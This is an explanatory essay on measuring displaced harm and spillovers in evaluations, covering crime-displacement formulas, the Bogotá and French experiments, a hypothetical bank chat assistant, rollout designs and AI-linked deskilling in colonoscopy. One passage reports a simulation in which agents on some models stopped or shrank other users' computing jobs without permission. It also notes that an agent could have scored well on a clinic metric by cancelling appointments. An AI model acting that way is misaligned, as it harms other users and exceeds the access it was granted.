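WDQ = (D₁/C₁ − D₀/C₀) / (R₁/C₁ − R₀/C₀) = 0.306 / −0.333 = −0.92

The denominator, which the Center calls the success measure, is the net effect with its sign reversed, so a negative value means success.

The total net effect (TNE) is the number of complaints prevented in both places together:

TNE = [R₀(C₁/C₀) − R₁] + [D₀(C₁/C₀) − D₁] = [360 − 240] + [180 − 290] = 120 − 110 = 10

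Each bracket is the count predicted from the control area's trend minus the actual count. The WDQ equals the second bracket divided by the first, −110/120, which makes it easier to interpret. Of the 160 complaints that disappeared from the chat, 40 would have disappeared anyway, 110 have apparently moved to phone or branches, and 10 are gone. The target metric shows a clear success, but 92% of the 120-complaint reduction beyond the expected drop has apparently moved to other channels.

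The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives this scale:

| WDQ | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Diffusion of benefits, larger than the gain in the treated area |
| 0 to 1 | Diffusion of benefits, smaller than the gain |
| 0 | Neither |
| 0 to −1 | Displacement, smaller than the gain |
| Below −1 | Displacement larger than the gain |

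As with the rings in the New Deal study, the scale applies only where the treated area improved relative to the control area. Otherwise there is no prevented harm to displace, and the sign of the WDQ reverses. Suppose chat complaints had stayed at 400 while those in the control region fell to 360, and phone complaints had still risen to 290. Both channels would have done worse than expected, but the WDQ would be −110/−40, or +2.75, which on the scale means a large diffusion of benefits.

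According to the COPS Office's *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide from the US Department of Justice, the formulas apply to any form of displacement, so the catchment count could be card disputes three months later instead of phone calls. With several catchment areas, the evaluator adds one bracketed term to the TNE for each. The bank would have to watch for double counting, because a customer who phones and then writes to the ombudsman has made two complaints about one problem.

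Calculating the brackets before the quotient is safer. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* uses a project in a neighbourhood of rented homes in Lancashire, England. Crime fell from 207 to 110 in the neighbourhood and from 178 to 157 around it, while it rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The Center correctly calculates that the project prevented about 131 crimes, but gives the WDQ as 0.411. The brackets are 103.7 and 26.8, so the WDQ should be 0.26.

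### How the quotient misleads

The WDQ becomes very large in magnitude when the treated area has hardly changed. If the bank's chat complaints had fallen only to 350, the first bracket would be 10 instead of 120 and the WDQ would be −11. At 359 complaints the WDQ would be −110, and at 361 it would be +110. The TNE would barely change between those last two cases, from −109 to −111.

The result also depends on the control area, which Bowers and Johnson list among the method's problems. If the control region's chat complaints had ended at a different number, the same assistant would have earned a different verdict:

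| Control region's chat complaints, after | WDQ | TNE |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | −0.56 | 70 |
| 360 | −0.92 | 10 |
| 320 | −1.63 | −50 |

A count of 360 typically varies by about 19 by chance, so the top and bottom rows each differ from the middle row by only about twice that.

Choosing the wrong control can make displacement look like success. In an example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Consider geographical and temporal displacement*, crime falls from 100 to 75 in a treated area, rises from 100 to 110 next door and stays at 100 in a distant area. An evaluator who uses the neighbouring area as the control will conclude that the project prevented 35 crimes. With the distant area as the control, the estimate for the treated area is 25. If the ten extra crimes next door were displaced from the treated area, the project prevented only 15 overall.

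Finally, the WDQ has no standard error, the usual measure of how far chance might have shifted an estimate. This matters because the WDQ can change a lot with the period chosen, as Cahill (2011) found in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*. She studied crime around public housing that the city of Milwaukee was rebuilding, using several periods and two rings around the site. In five of twelve combinations of period and crime type, crime in the rebuilt area had not improved relative to the control, so she reported no WDQ. For violent and other personal crime in the outer ring, the WDQ was −1.42 when she compared the 15 months before construction with the 15 months after it, which means that displacement was larger than the gain. With 18 months on each side, it was −0.02, or almost no displacement. Cahill recommends the WDQ for its simplicity,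 but only as a description.

### Subtracting instead of dividing

Wheeler and Ratcliffe (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, replaced the ratios with differences. Their weighted displacement difference (WDD) needs one more pair of counts than the WDQ, from a control area for the catchment area. With Δ meaning the count after minus the count before, the formula is:

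WDD = ΔR − ΔC + ΔD − ΔK = −160 − (−40) + 90 − (−20) = −10

A negative WDD means harm has fallen. WDD and TNE generally differ, but the bank's result matches its TNE of 10 because each control count started equal to the count it is compared with, and both control counts fell by 10%.

The standard error is the square root of the sum of all eight counts, here √2,270, or about 48. This assumes that each count has a Poisson distribution, as counts of independent events do when the events occur at a steady average rate. The variance of a Poisson count, which is the square of its standard error, equals its average, so a single count is also an estimate of its own variance. When independent counts are added or subtracted, their variances add.

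Setting the catchment counts to zero gives the result for the chat alone, and setting the chat counts to zero gives the result for the phone and branches:

| | WDD | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −120 | 37 | −193 to −47 |
| Phone and branch | +110 | 29 | +52 to +168 |
| Together | −10 | 48 | −103 to +83 |

The bank can be fairly confident that chat complaints fell and other complaints rose, but it can't tell whether the total went up or down. The top two rows show large effects in opposite directions, so the bottom row isn't evidence that the assistant had no effect.

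The share that moved is also uncertain. The best estimate is still 92% of the gain, but the interval runs from about 38% to 250%, using Fieller's method, a standard way of finding an interval for the ratio of two uncertain estimates. The data are consistent with most of the gain being real, but also with the assistant having made matters much worse.

Collecting more data would help, but slowly. If each count covers one month and the effects stay the same, the bank would need about 87 months of data before the launch and about 87 after it to distinguish a net fall of 10 a month from zero. Looking for a large net effect, or removing unrelated complaints from the catchment area, is more realistic.

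Small counts make effects even harder to detect. If each of the eight counts averages five, the standard error is about 6.3, and only a net fall of more than 12 would be distinguishable from chance. Wheeler and Ratcliffe call this a nearly impossible standard for a treated area that started with only five crimes. A non-significant result in such a case is very weak evidence about whether the intervention worked.

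### When the simple version is not enough

Because complaints tend to arrive in clusters, the true standard error is larger than the formula gives. If the bank's complaints always arrived in batches of four, all three standard errors would double, and even the fall in chat complaints would no longer be distinguishable from chance. Wheeler suggests that real crime data may require an effect of three standard errors instead of two. The bank's chat and phone effects would each pass that test. The bank can also check for clustering by comparing the variance of its weekly counts before the launch with their average. The two should be about equal for Poisson counts.

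The WDD also assumes that, without the intervention, the treated and control areas would have changed by the same number of incidents. This assumption is unreasonable when the areas differ greatly in size. If crime falls from 100 to 90 in the treated area and from 10 to 9 in the control area, both have fallen by 10%, but the WDD implies that the intervention prevented nine crimes.

*The Relative Incident Rate Ratio Effect Size for Count-Based Impact Evaluations* (Wilson, 2022) offers a measure that compares proportional changes. For the bank's chat it is (240/400)/(360/400), or 0.67, a fall of a third relative to the control. For phone and branch complaints it is 1.61, a rise of 61%. The WDD fits better if past complaints in the two regions rose and fell by similar numbers, and Wilson's ratio fits better if they moved by similar percentages. However, the 33% fall and the 61% rise can't be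 added together, because they are percentages of different totals. Wheeler therefore prefers the WDD for an organisation that wants to know how many incidents it has prevented, and the ratio for comparing many studies.

With weekly counts or several regions, regression is usually better than either. A regression model predicts each count from the region, the channel, the week and whether the assistant was running, and the coefficient on the last of these estimates the assistant's effect. Regression can also account for changes in the number of customers and measure clustering, which can't be measured from only eight numbers. In *Staggered Treatment Effect DiD count models*, Wheeler shows how to get the WDD itself from a regression. He also warns that the traditional model can give misleading results when an intervention starts at different times in different places and its effect varies.

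### Extra patrols in Camden

For seven weeks from 22 December 2004, police in Camden, New Jersey, sent extra uniformed patrols to places with a lot of crime. Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* (2011), compared this period, and the seven weeks after it, with the seven weeks before. They drew the catchment area with the help of local officers and used the rest of the city as the control. Their published percentages are precise enough to recover the counts of violent crime, drug offences, vehicle crime and burglary combined:

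| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrolled area | 63 | 78 | 35 |
| Catchment area | 101 | 74 | 77 |
| Rest of the city, change from before | – | −18.4% | −8.3% |

Recorded crime rose in the patrolled area during the operation, so the WDQ for that period is meaningless. Drug offences rose from 21 to 38, which was more than the overall increase. Ratcliffe and Breen point out that police generally record drug offences only when they detect them themselves, so adding police raises the recorded number.

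After the operation, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) was 0.686, and the researchers concluded that benefits had spread to the surrounding area. The patrolled area had 22.8 fewer crimes than the citywide trend predicted and the catchment area had 15.6 fewer, so the total net effect (TNE) was about 38 fewer crimes.

If the counts are Poisson, the standard error of the 15.6 is about 14, so the apparent diffusion could easily be chance. The TNE has a standard error of about 18, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. Drug offences also account for half the fall in the patrolled area, and it is hard to know how much of that drop came from police stopping offences and how much from police no longer noticing them.

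The results for single types of crime show how misleading the WDQ can be when crime in the patrolled area stays close to the citywide trend. For violent crime during the operation, the WDQ was −108.5, which Ratcliffe and Breen describe as a displacement effect. But violent crime in the catchment area had fallen from 26 to 12. In the patrolled area it had risen from 13 to 14, when the citywide trend predicted 13.9, so the formula divided a large improvement by a tiny deterioration. For vehicle crime after the operation, the WDQ was −42.5. The patrolled area had 13 offences where the trend predicted 13.2, and the catchment area had about nine more than expected. The increase might be displacement, but an operation that prevented an estimated 0.2 offences is very unlikely to have displaced nine.

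### Weighting by severity

The calculation so far counts every complaint equally. But a customer who phones the bank after the assistant has misled her may have been without her money for another week, and she has had to explain the problem twice. If each complaint that moves does three times as much harm as a complaint in the chat, the added complaints do as much harm as 330 chat complaints. Subtracting the 120 avoided complaints leaves a net increase in harm equivalent to 210 chat complaints.

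*Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights* (Wheeler, 2020) explains how to calculate the uncertainty. The evaluator multiplies each estimate by its weight and each variance by the square of its weight, then sums the estimates and the variances separately. For the bank, a weight of three gives a variance of 1,400 + 9 × 870 = 9,230 and a standard error of about 96. The 95% interval of +22 to +398 indicates net harm at this weight, whereas the unweighted total could not show whether the assistant did more good than harm.

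That conclusion depends on the weight, so the bank should also find the weights at which it changes. The best estimate becomes a net loss once a moved complaint does about 9% more harm than a chat complaint (120/110 ≈ 1.09). The interval excludes zero once the weight exceeds about 2.6. A manager who thinks the right weight is two would have reason to worry about the assistant, but not proof that it does more harm than good.

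Criminologists take weights from sentencing data, estimates of what each crime costs the police, and public surveys on how serious different crimes are. The bank could use the average refund, the time a case takes to resolve, or a survey of its customers. It should choose the weights before it sees the results, since a small change in them can reverse the conclusion.

Wheeler advises leaving out of the weighted total any type of crime with fewer than five incidents in any cell of the table, even murder, because a heavy weight on a few cases makes the interval unreliable. The bank should still investigate harms that are left out for this reason. If two customers missed a mortgage payment after the assistant misinformed them, the details of those two cases will be more useful than a weighted total that includes them.

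### Harms without a common unit

Sometimes no weight seems defensible. The bank may find that its assistant also caused staff to spend 60 more hours correcting records, and nobody knows how many complaints an hour of tedious work is worth. The COPS Office's guide lets evaluators apply the formulas to each kind of harm separately or combine several kinds into one composite measure. Separate results are usually better, because a composite hides its weights.

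The separate results may be enough to reach a verdict. If every kind of harm has fallen, or every kind has risen, the verdict is the same however the harms are weighted. If some have risen and others have fallen, the evaluator can calculate the exchange rate at which the gains and losses balance and ask the people responsible whether they value the gains above or below that rate. The bank's best estimate is 10 complaints prevented for 60 extra hours of staff time, or six hours per complaint. Most managers could say whether preventing a complaint is worth six hours, even if they could not say exactly how many hours it is worth.

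The calculation should also use the ends of the interval. If the assistant prevented 103 complaints, each one took about 35 minutes of staff time to prevent. If it added 83, the staff hours brought no benefit. For this bank, a better estimate of how many complaints the assistant prevents would be more useful than a long debate over what an hour is worth.

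## Arranging a rollout so that spillovers can be seen

The bank launched its assistant in one region and not in another, so it could estimate how many complaints had moved. Most organisations use a simpler A/B test, giving the AI system to a random half of their users and comparing the two halves. Randomisation makes the halves alike at the start, but it does not stop harm from moving between them afterwards.

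Suppose each half would have had 300 incidents without the system. The system removes 120 from the treated half, but 60 of them reappear in the control half. The treated half then has 180 incidents and the control half has 360, so a comparison of the two suggests that the system prevented 180. But the total fell from 600 to 540, so it prevented only 60.

If a fraction *s* of the harm avoided in the treatment group moves into the control group, the measured effect is (1 + *s*) times the treatment group's gain, while the true total is (1 − *s*) times that gain. If all 120 incidents had moved, the test would have shown 240 avoided when the true number was zero. When benefits spread to the control group instead, *s* is negative and the test understates the total effect.

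A smaller pilot removes most of this bias but still misses the moved harm. Suppose the organisation treats 1,000 users and leaves 9,000 alone, with the same starting rate of 300 incidents per 1,000 users. Incidents in the control group rise from 2,700 to 2,760, or about 307 per 1,000. Comparing the two groups' rates suggests that the treatment avoided 127 incidents, close to the treated group's actual drop of 120. But the total across both groups has fallen by only 60, and the increase in the control group is hard to detect because chance alone typically changes a count of 2,700 by about 52.

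### How AI trials contaminate their control groups

Many trials of generative AI randomise individuals. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial at Alibaba that used ID numbers to decide which of 5,940 newly hired customer service agents would have an AI assistant. If an assisted agent closes a chat too early, the customer may come back and reach an agent in the control group. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), 66 firms randomly assigned AI licences among their own workers. A worker without a licence could end up correcting what a licensed colleague had produced, and the resulting difference between the two groups would be counted as a benefit of the AI.

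Treated and control users may also depend on the same staff. If an AI system flags some customers for an urgent call, everyone else may wait longer. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) cites work by Boutilier and colleagues on treatments delivered by staff with limited time. The measured effect depends on how many staff the experimenters recruit and how they assign the treatment.

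Marketplace experiments that gave the two groups separate budgets revealed a bias of up to 230% of the effect size, according to *The Price of Isolation* (2026). When a marketplace can randomise both sides, such as buyers and sellers, analysts can correct some of the bias afterwards. *The Double Diagonal Estimator* (Chawla and Syrgkanis, 2026) compares pairs in which both sides are treated with pairs in which neither is, and uses the mixed pairs for the correction. In the paper's simplified model of a market, the true effect lies between this method's estimate, which is too low, and the usual one, which is too high.

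Another check is to drop the controls most likely to be contaminated. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) dropped researchers linked to colleagues who used AI. The estimated productivity gain for 2025 was 81% without those linked before AI use began, and 88% without those linked at any time. As the paper acknowledges, this does not put a limit on the size of any spillover. Two researchers who compete for space in the same journal may never have worked together, so this check can miss spillovers between them.

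### The Bogotá experiment

It is better to plan for contamination in advance. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2016 experiment in which Bogotá did so on an unusual scale. The city has 136,984 street segments, each running between two intersections. Officials and police chose 1,919 segments with security problems, and a lottery determined what each would receive.

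Police nearly doubled their patrols on 756 of them for eight months, adding 77 minutes a day to the usual 92. The city also assigned 201 segments to extra services, mainly street-light repairs and rubbish clearance, and 75 of these had the extra patrols as well. Because the police force did not grow, the extra patrols took time from other streets. To keep that loss small, the researchers treated at most two of the roughly 130 segments in each patrol district, so each of the others lost only about a minute of patrol time a day.

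The researchers split the control segments by their distance from the nearest treated segment: under 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, and beyond 500 metres. They had decided beforehand to merge the outer two groups if crime did not differ significantly between them. It did not, so they used control segments more than 250 metres away as the comparison for both the treated streets and their neighbours. They also had crime records for 77,848 other segments within 250 metres of a study segment.

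On the treated streets, extra patrols reduced reported crime by an estimated 13% and extra services by an estimated 18%, but neither result was statistically significant. Streets that received both had 57% less crime, which was significant. When the analysis allowed for this combined effect, neither measure showed any benefit on its own. The estimated number of crimes prevented across all treated streets was about 100 in the simpler analysis and almost zero in the one that allowed for the combined effect.

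Near the extra patrols, crime rose by an estimated 0.019 per segment, or one additional crime for every 53 segments over eight months. No resident would notice such a change, but across 52,095 segments it adds up to about 990 crimes. The citywide estimates, from the analysis that allows for the combined effect, are:

| Reported crime, whole city | Estimated change | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1,000 (2.6%) | −500 to +2,300 |
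| Property | +1,380 (5%) | +150 to +2,450 |
| Violent | −370 (3%) | −960 to +160 |

Blattman and colleagues suggest that thieves have a lasting motive and go elsewhere, whereas a drunken fight that police prevent may not happen later or in another place. This explanation fits the pattern in the table, but the researchers urge caution about the pattern because they did not adjust for testing several types of crime.

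Displacement cannot explain all of the estimated increase. The study segments averaged a little over one reported crime each during the eight months, so the treated segments would have had roughly 1,000 in total without the programme. To displace 1,000 crimes, the programme would have had to prevent every crime on the treated streets, but it prevented about 100 at most. The real increase was probably much smaller than the best estimate, or had other causes as well.

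The experiment is more informative about total crime. In the version published in 2021, Blattman and colleagues conclude that the programme did not meaningfully or significantly reduce crime, that crime seems to have moved nearby, and that they can rule out a total reduction of more than 2%. An evaluator who looked only at the streets that received both measures would have reported a fall of more than half.

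### Why earlier studies could not settle the matter

The Bogotá result conflicts with reviews of hot-spot policing, which concentrates patrols on small high-crime places. These reviews found that, on average, benefits spread to nearby streets. But the median study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, too few to reliably detect a spillover of even 0.4 or 0.5 standard deviations. The Bogotá researchers expected to be able to detect a spillover of 0.02 standard deviations.

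Pooling small studies should help only if their margins of error are right. Blattman and colleagues point to one meta-analysis in which 8 of 13 spillover estimates had p-values below 0.001, although the median number of target places in those eight studies was under 30. Such precision is implausible when a study many times larger was far less precise. They think the usual direction of spillovers is unsettled, and their own interval for the effect of patrols on nearby insecurity barely includes the average from the reviews.

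Small studies also have trouble detecting displaced crime when it spreads thinly, as in Andresen's example of nine neighbourhoods. Santiago Tobón, one of the Bogotá researchers, gave a similar example in an interview with Méndez Beck in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. If police clear 50 hot spots of ten crimes each, the gain is obvious, but if those crimes spread evenly over 20 neighbouring streets per hot spot, each street has only half an extra crime.

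### Fuzzy clustering and randomisation inference

In an experiment as dense as Bogotá's, a street's location also affects how likely it is to be near a treated segment. A busy street in the centre has many study segments around it, so almost any random assignment will treat at least one of them. A street on the outskirts may have no study segments nearby. Comparing streets near treated segments with streets far from them therefore partly compares the centre with the outskirts, and the higher crime in the centre can look like displacement.

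Neighbouring streets also tend to fall in the same group, because a treated segment near one is usually near the others. Tens of thousands of segments then provide only as much information as a few dozen clusters, and ordinary standard errors are too small. Analysts can correct for clusters with known boundaries, such as schools, but these clusters have none, so the problem is called fuzzy clustering.

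To deal with the first problem, the researchers simulated the lottery many times and recorded how often each segment landed in each group. They then gave more weight to segments that had landed in an unlikely group. For the second they used randomisation inference, which works like this:

1. Assume that the programme had no effect anywhere, so that every street would have had the same crime whatever the lottery had decided.
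2. Rerun the lottery on a computer thousands of times, and calculate the apparent effect each time from the real crime figures.
3. Count how often an imaginary lottery gives an effect at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.
4. Average the imaginary effects. If the average is not zero, the method is biased, and the researchers subtract the bias from their estimate.

Without these corrections, the estimated spillovers would have been much larger and highly significant, and the researchers would have greatly exaggerated how much crime the police had moved.

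An organisation can use the same procedure when it gives an AI system to some teams in a dense network. It needs only a record of how the lottery worked and which teams are close to one another.

### Varying the share of people treated

In France, researchers varied how many job seekers received help finding work so they could measure losses among the competing job seekers who didn't. The government was paying private agencies to find jobs for graduates under 30 who had been out of stable work for at least six months. An agency could earn up to €2,100 per graduate, most of it only if the graduate found a lasting job and kept it. The agency earned just as much if that job would otherwise have gone to someone else.

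In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues used a design now called randomised saturation. They sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, a lottery determined which area would offer the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its eligible jobseekers. A second lottery chose which jobseekers would receive the offer.

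An ordinary trial compares treated people only with their untreated neighbours. This design also includes people in areas where nobody was treated, and comparing them with the untreated neighbours shows any harm the programme did to those it left out.

Among people without a job at the start, those offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have stable work after eight months than their untreated neighbours. An ordinary trial would have measured only this difference. But the neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have stable work than similar people in areas without the programme, so the real gain for those offered help was about 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

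The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level. It was concentrated among men, which the researchers could not explain, and was larger where jobs were scarce. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised evaluations, untreated jobseekers in very competitive markets were 7.7 points less likely to have stable work. Treated jobseekers' advantage over their untreated neighbours had disappeared after a year.

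Crépon and colleagues used five treatment shares to test whether losses grew with the share treated, but they could not show that they did. Eligible graduates made up only about 19% of young jobseekers, so raising the share of graduates treated from 25% to 75% changed the share of all young jobseekers treated by less than ten percentage points. Only 35% of those offered help took it up, which weakened the contrast further.

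A later experiment did find an effect of scale. In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) varied the share of jobseekers in each region who saw vacancy information and suggested occupations on an online dashboard. Where fewer than half saw it, those who did worked and earned 8.5–9.5% more. The researchers found that at higher shares, jobseekers who saw the dashboard applied for similar vacancies and reduced one another's gains. A small pilot of such a system would therefore have overstated the benefits of a full launch.

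AI recommendations do not always have this effect. In *How can AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) tested a machine-learning recommender on Sweden's largest online job board, randomising vacancies, jobseekers and whole markets. Employment among treated jobseekers rose by 0.6%, and the researchers found little sign that these jobseekers crowded others out. One possible reason is that personalised recommendations send people to different vacancies.

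### When every user has an agent

AI agents that act for individual users compete for shared resources, so an agent that works well for one person may work badly when everyone has one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated four such situations. In each, it compared a single agent that served all the users with a team of agents, one per user, that could exchange messages.

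The table gives results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The first two rows show how much of the best achievable value the agents delivered, and the third shows the share of urgent patients the agents succeeded for.

| Shared resource | One agent for all (Opus / Sonnet) | One agent each (Opus / Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
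| Clinic calendar | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

In the fourth situation, a group order or booking, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the team did.

The clinic case is a good example of including displacement in the metric. The clinic's calendar was full, so booking an urgent patient meant moving someone else's routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues counted a success only if the urgent patient was seen in time and the other patient had a new appointment. If they had counted only urgent bookings, an agent could have scored well by cancelling routine appointments without rescheduling them.

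Some agents also harmed other users directly. When the computing budget was shared, agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually achieved more in total, so an evaluator who tracked only the group's result would have approved of the interference.

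Some of the shortfall is work that was never done, not displacement. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, better instructions were enough to raise the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95%, above that of the single agent. Because the simulations were built around scarce resources, we can't infer from them how often real users' agents will clash. But they do show why giving agents to a few scattered users is a poor way to test for spillovers, since those agents would rarely meet.

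### Four designs for an AI rollout

An organisation that controls its own launch has at least four ways to make spillovers visible, which it can combine:

| Design | What it detects | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise whole teams, regions or markets | The total effect, including harm that moves within a unit | Precision, because there are fewer independent units | Harm crosses between units, or there are too few of them |
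| Vary the share treated | Losses among the untreated, and effects that change with scale | Many regions, some with no treatment | The treated are a small part of the group affected |
| Switch on and off by period | The total effect in a market too connected to divide | Repeated disruption for staff and users | Harm arrives after the switch, or people cannot unlearn what the AI taught them |
| Keep some regions untouched | Slow effects, long after the launch elsewhere | Later benefits for those regions | Something else happens there, or the effects reach them anyway |

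**Whole teams or regions.** Randomising by group can severely reduce precision. Statisticians estimate the loss with the factor 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people in each group and *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that lies between groups. If the bank randomises 40 teams of 25 agents and *ρ* is 0.1, the factor is 3.4, and its 1,000 agents provide about as much information as 294 independent ones.

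With very few units, even a large measured effect is weak evidence of a real one. Three regions can be chosen from six in only 20 ways, so even the most favourable result possible would occur by chance one time in 20. With ten regions, there are 252 ways to choose five, and that chance falls to one in 252. The bank's comparison of one region with one other allows only two ways to assign the regions, so it depends almost entirely on the assumption that they would otherwise have changed alike.

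The units should be large enough that harm displaced by the deployment stays inside them. Crépon and colleagues used local labour markets partly because only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had to relocate for it. Phone and branch complaints mostly stay within a bank's regions, but fraudsters can work from anywhere. Larger units might also reduce displacement. Blattman and colleagues suggest treating clusters of neighbouring streets, and recovering some of the precision lost by having fewer units by repeating the lottery at regular intervals.

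Dividing a market can have drawbacks. *The Price of Isolation* argues that fully separating both sides of an online platform, often seen as the gold standard, has a measurable downside on the content side. People may also object when they discover that they are in the group treated worse. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) notes that the grocery service Instacart said in December 2025 that it would end its price tests, after reports that shoppers had paid different prices for the same item in the same shop.

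The bank could vary the share of customers offered the assistant by region, offering it to none, half or all of them. It could then look for harm that moved between customers by comparing untreated customers in half-treated regions with customers in untreated regions. It could test whether the assistant becomes less useful as more people have it by comparing treated customers in half-treated and fully treated regions. Before starting, the bank should work out how much of the affected group the treatment will reach, because limited reach weakened the French experiment.

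**Switching on and off.** Companies can switch the assistant on or off for the whole market at once, which they call a switchback. Nobody in the control group is then exposed to treated users on the same day. But harm caused in an "on" week can show up in the "off" week that follows. If the assistant removes 120 complaints from the "on" weeks but 60 of them arrive in the "off" weeks instead, the comparison will again show 180 avoided instead of 60. Longer periods help, as does ignoring the first days after each switch, but neither helps much with card disputes that arrive two months later.

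Alibaba's trial lasted four weeks, and the company gave the assistant to all agents the next day. After that, it had no control group for checking whether, for example, assisted agents learned the job more slowly. Withholding the assistant from a few regions for a year would have preserved the comparison. These regions should be chosen by lottery, because managers tend to withhold a system from the places where they expect trouble.

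If an organisation will accept only one of these designs, keeping several randomly chosen regions untouched is probably the best for finding displacement. It estimates the total effect if the organisation counts harm in every channel, in both the treated and untouched regions. It will not show who bears the displaced harm, because that requires varying the share treated.

### When everyone gets the model on the same day

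A company that releases a model to everyone at once has no untreated users left to compare against, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the model's effects from those of anything else that changed that month. Several weaker methods remain.

One way to detect spillovers is to compare places that use the model a lot with places that use it little. Suppose 60% of customers in some regions use the bank's app and 20% do in others. After the release, complaints through all channels fall by 2 more per 1,000 customers in the high-use regions than in the low-use ones. Dividing by the 40-point difference in use gives an estimated fall of 5 per 1,000 if everyone used the app. This assumes that complaints would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both kinds of region, which is doubtful if high-use regions have younger customers. Checking whether complaints in the two kinds of region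 moved together in the years before the release partly tests this assumption.

Spillovers can also be measured by randomising encouragement. A bank that can't withhold an AI assistant from anyone can still advertise it in half of its regions, chosen by lottery. If advertising raises use from 30% to 40%, the difference between the two groups of regions will be only a tenth of what it would be if everyone in one group used the assistant and no one in the other did. The bank would then need about 100 times as much data for the same relative precision, because the data required grows with the inverse square of the difference.

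Some releases don't reach everyone at once. A model may reach some countries late for legal reasons, or some firms may adopt it months after others, just as the software projects in He and colleagues' study adopted Cursor at different times. The countries and firms that don't yet use the model can serve as a control group, though not a random one, since early adopters usually differ from late ones.

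All of these methods need figures from before the release. The bank will still have its old complaint records, but it can't go back and ask customers about losses they never reported, so it should run that survey before the release.

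## Finding harm that appears later or when the AI is switched off

Comparing treated and untreated regions detects only harm that appears before measurement ends, which in Alibaba's trial was after four weeks. Other harm appears only when people who have been using the tool have to work without it.

### Crime that waits

Temporal displacement of crime takes two main forms. Offenders may move to hours when the police are absent, as some apparently did during Detroit's night-time curfew, or they may wait for a crackdown to end. But if crime returns after a crackdown, that doesn't necessarily mean offenders were waiting for it to end.

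Suppose a street has 20 burglaries a month, and three months of extra patrols halve that number, preventing 30. The next three months determine how much of the gain survives:

| Burglaries a month after the patrols end | What happened | Prevented over all six months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The deterrent effect outlasted the patrols | 45 |
| 20 | The effect ended, but nothing moved | 30 |
| 25 | Burglars postponed half of the 30 | 15 |
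| 30 | Burglars postponed all of them | 0 |

Only a rate above the original 20 is evidence of displacement. Camden's figures fit the first row, because the patrolled area had less recorded crime after the patrols left than before they came.

In the bank example, harm appears late when a customer believes the assistant and disputes the hotel's second charge two months afterwards. Other harm appears when the assistant is unavailable, such as when a support agent who has relied on it for a year struggles during an outage. Strictly speaking, the agent's lost skill is a side effect, but a metric collected only while the assistant is running will miss it.

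The benefit of an AI tool can also disappear at times an evaluation doesn't cover. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* analysed 1,700 examinations at a Montreal hospital. In a doctor's first three procedures of the day, the rate was 49.9% with AI and 39.4% without it. In later procedures, it was 39.9% with AI and 40.9% without it. The gain disappeared rather than shifting elsewhere, but an evaluator who sampled only the start of the day would have expected it to last.

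### Unassisted doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced detection software in late 2021. As part of a randomised trial, the software switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. The 19 doctors were veterans, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them. The researchers compared roughly three months before the introduction with three months after it:

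| | Examinations | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). An evaluator who had only the last two rows would have concluded that the software raised detection by three points. Even with assistance, detection was three points lower than in the first row, although chance could explain either three-point difference.

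Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the gains from AI, because doctors in the unassisted group might have been using AI on other patients and become worse at working without it. Randomising patients can't prevent this contamination, since using AI affects the doctor's own performance.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The software had arrived between 25 November and 14 December, and the researchers left out each centre's first 100 procedures with it, so most of the data from the second period must come from the busier months. Doctors with fuller schedules may look less carefully, and the researchers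 had no record of how long they spent looking.

The patients changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much more common in older people. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases, so nobody could adjust for it in those. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends to the possible explanations. It found no other study that directly tested for such a loss of skill.

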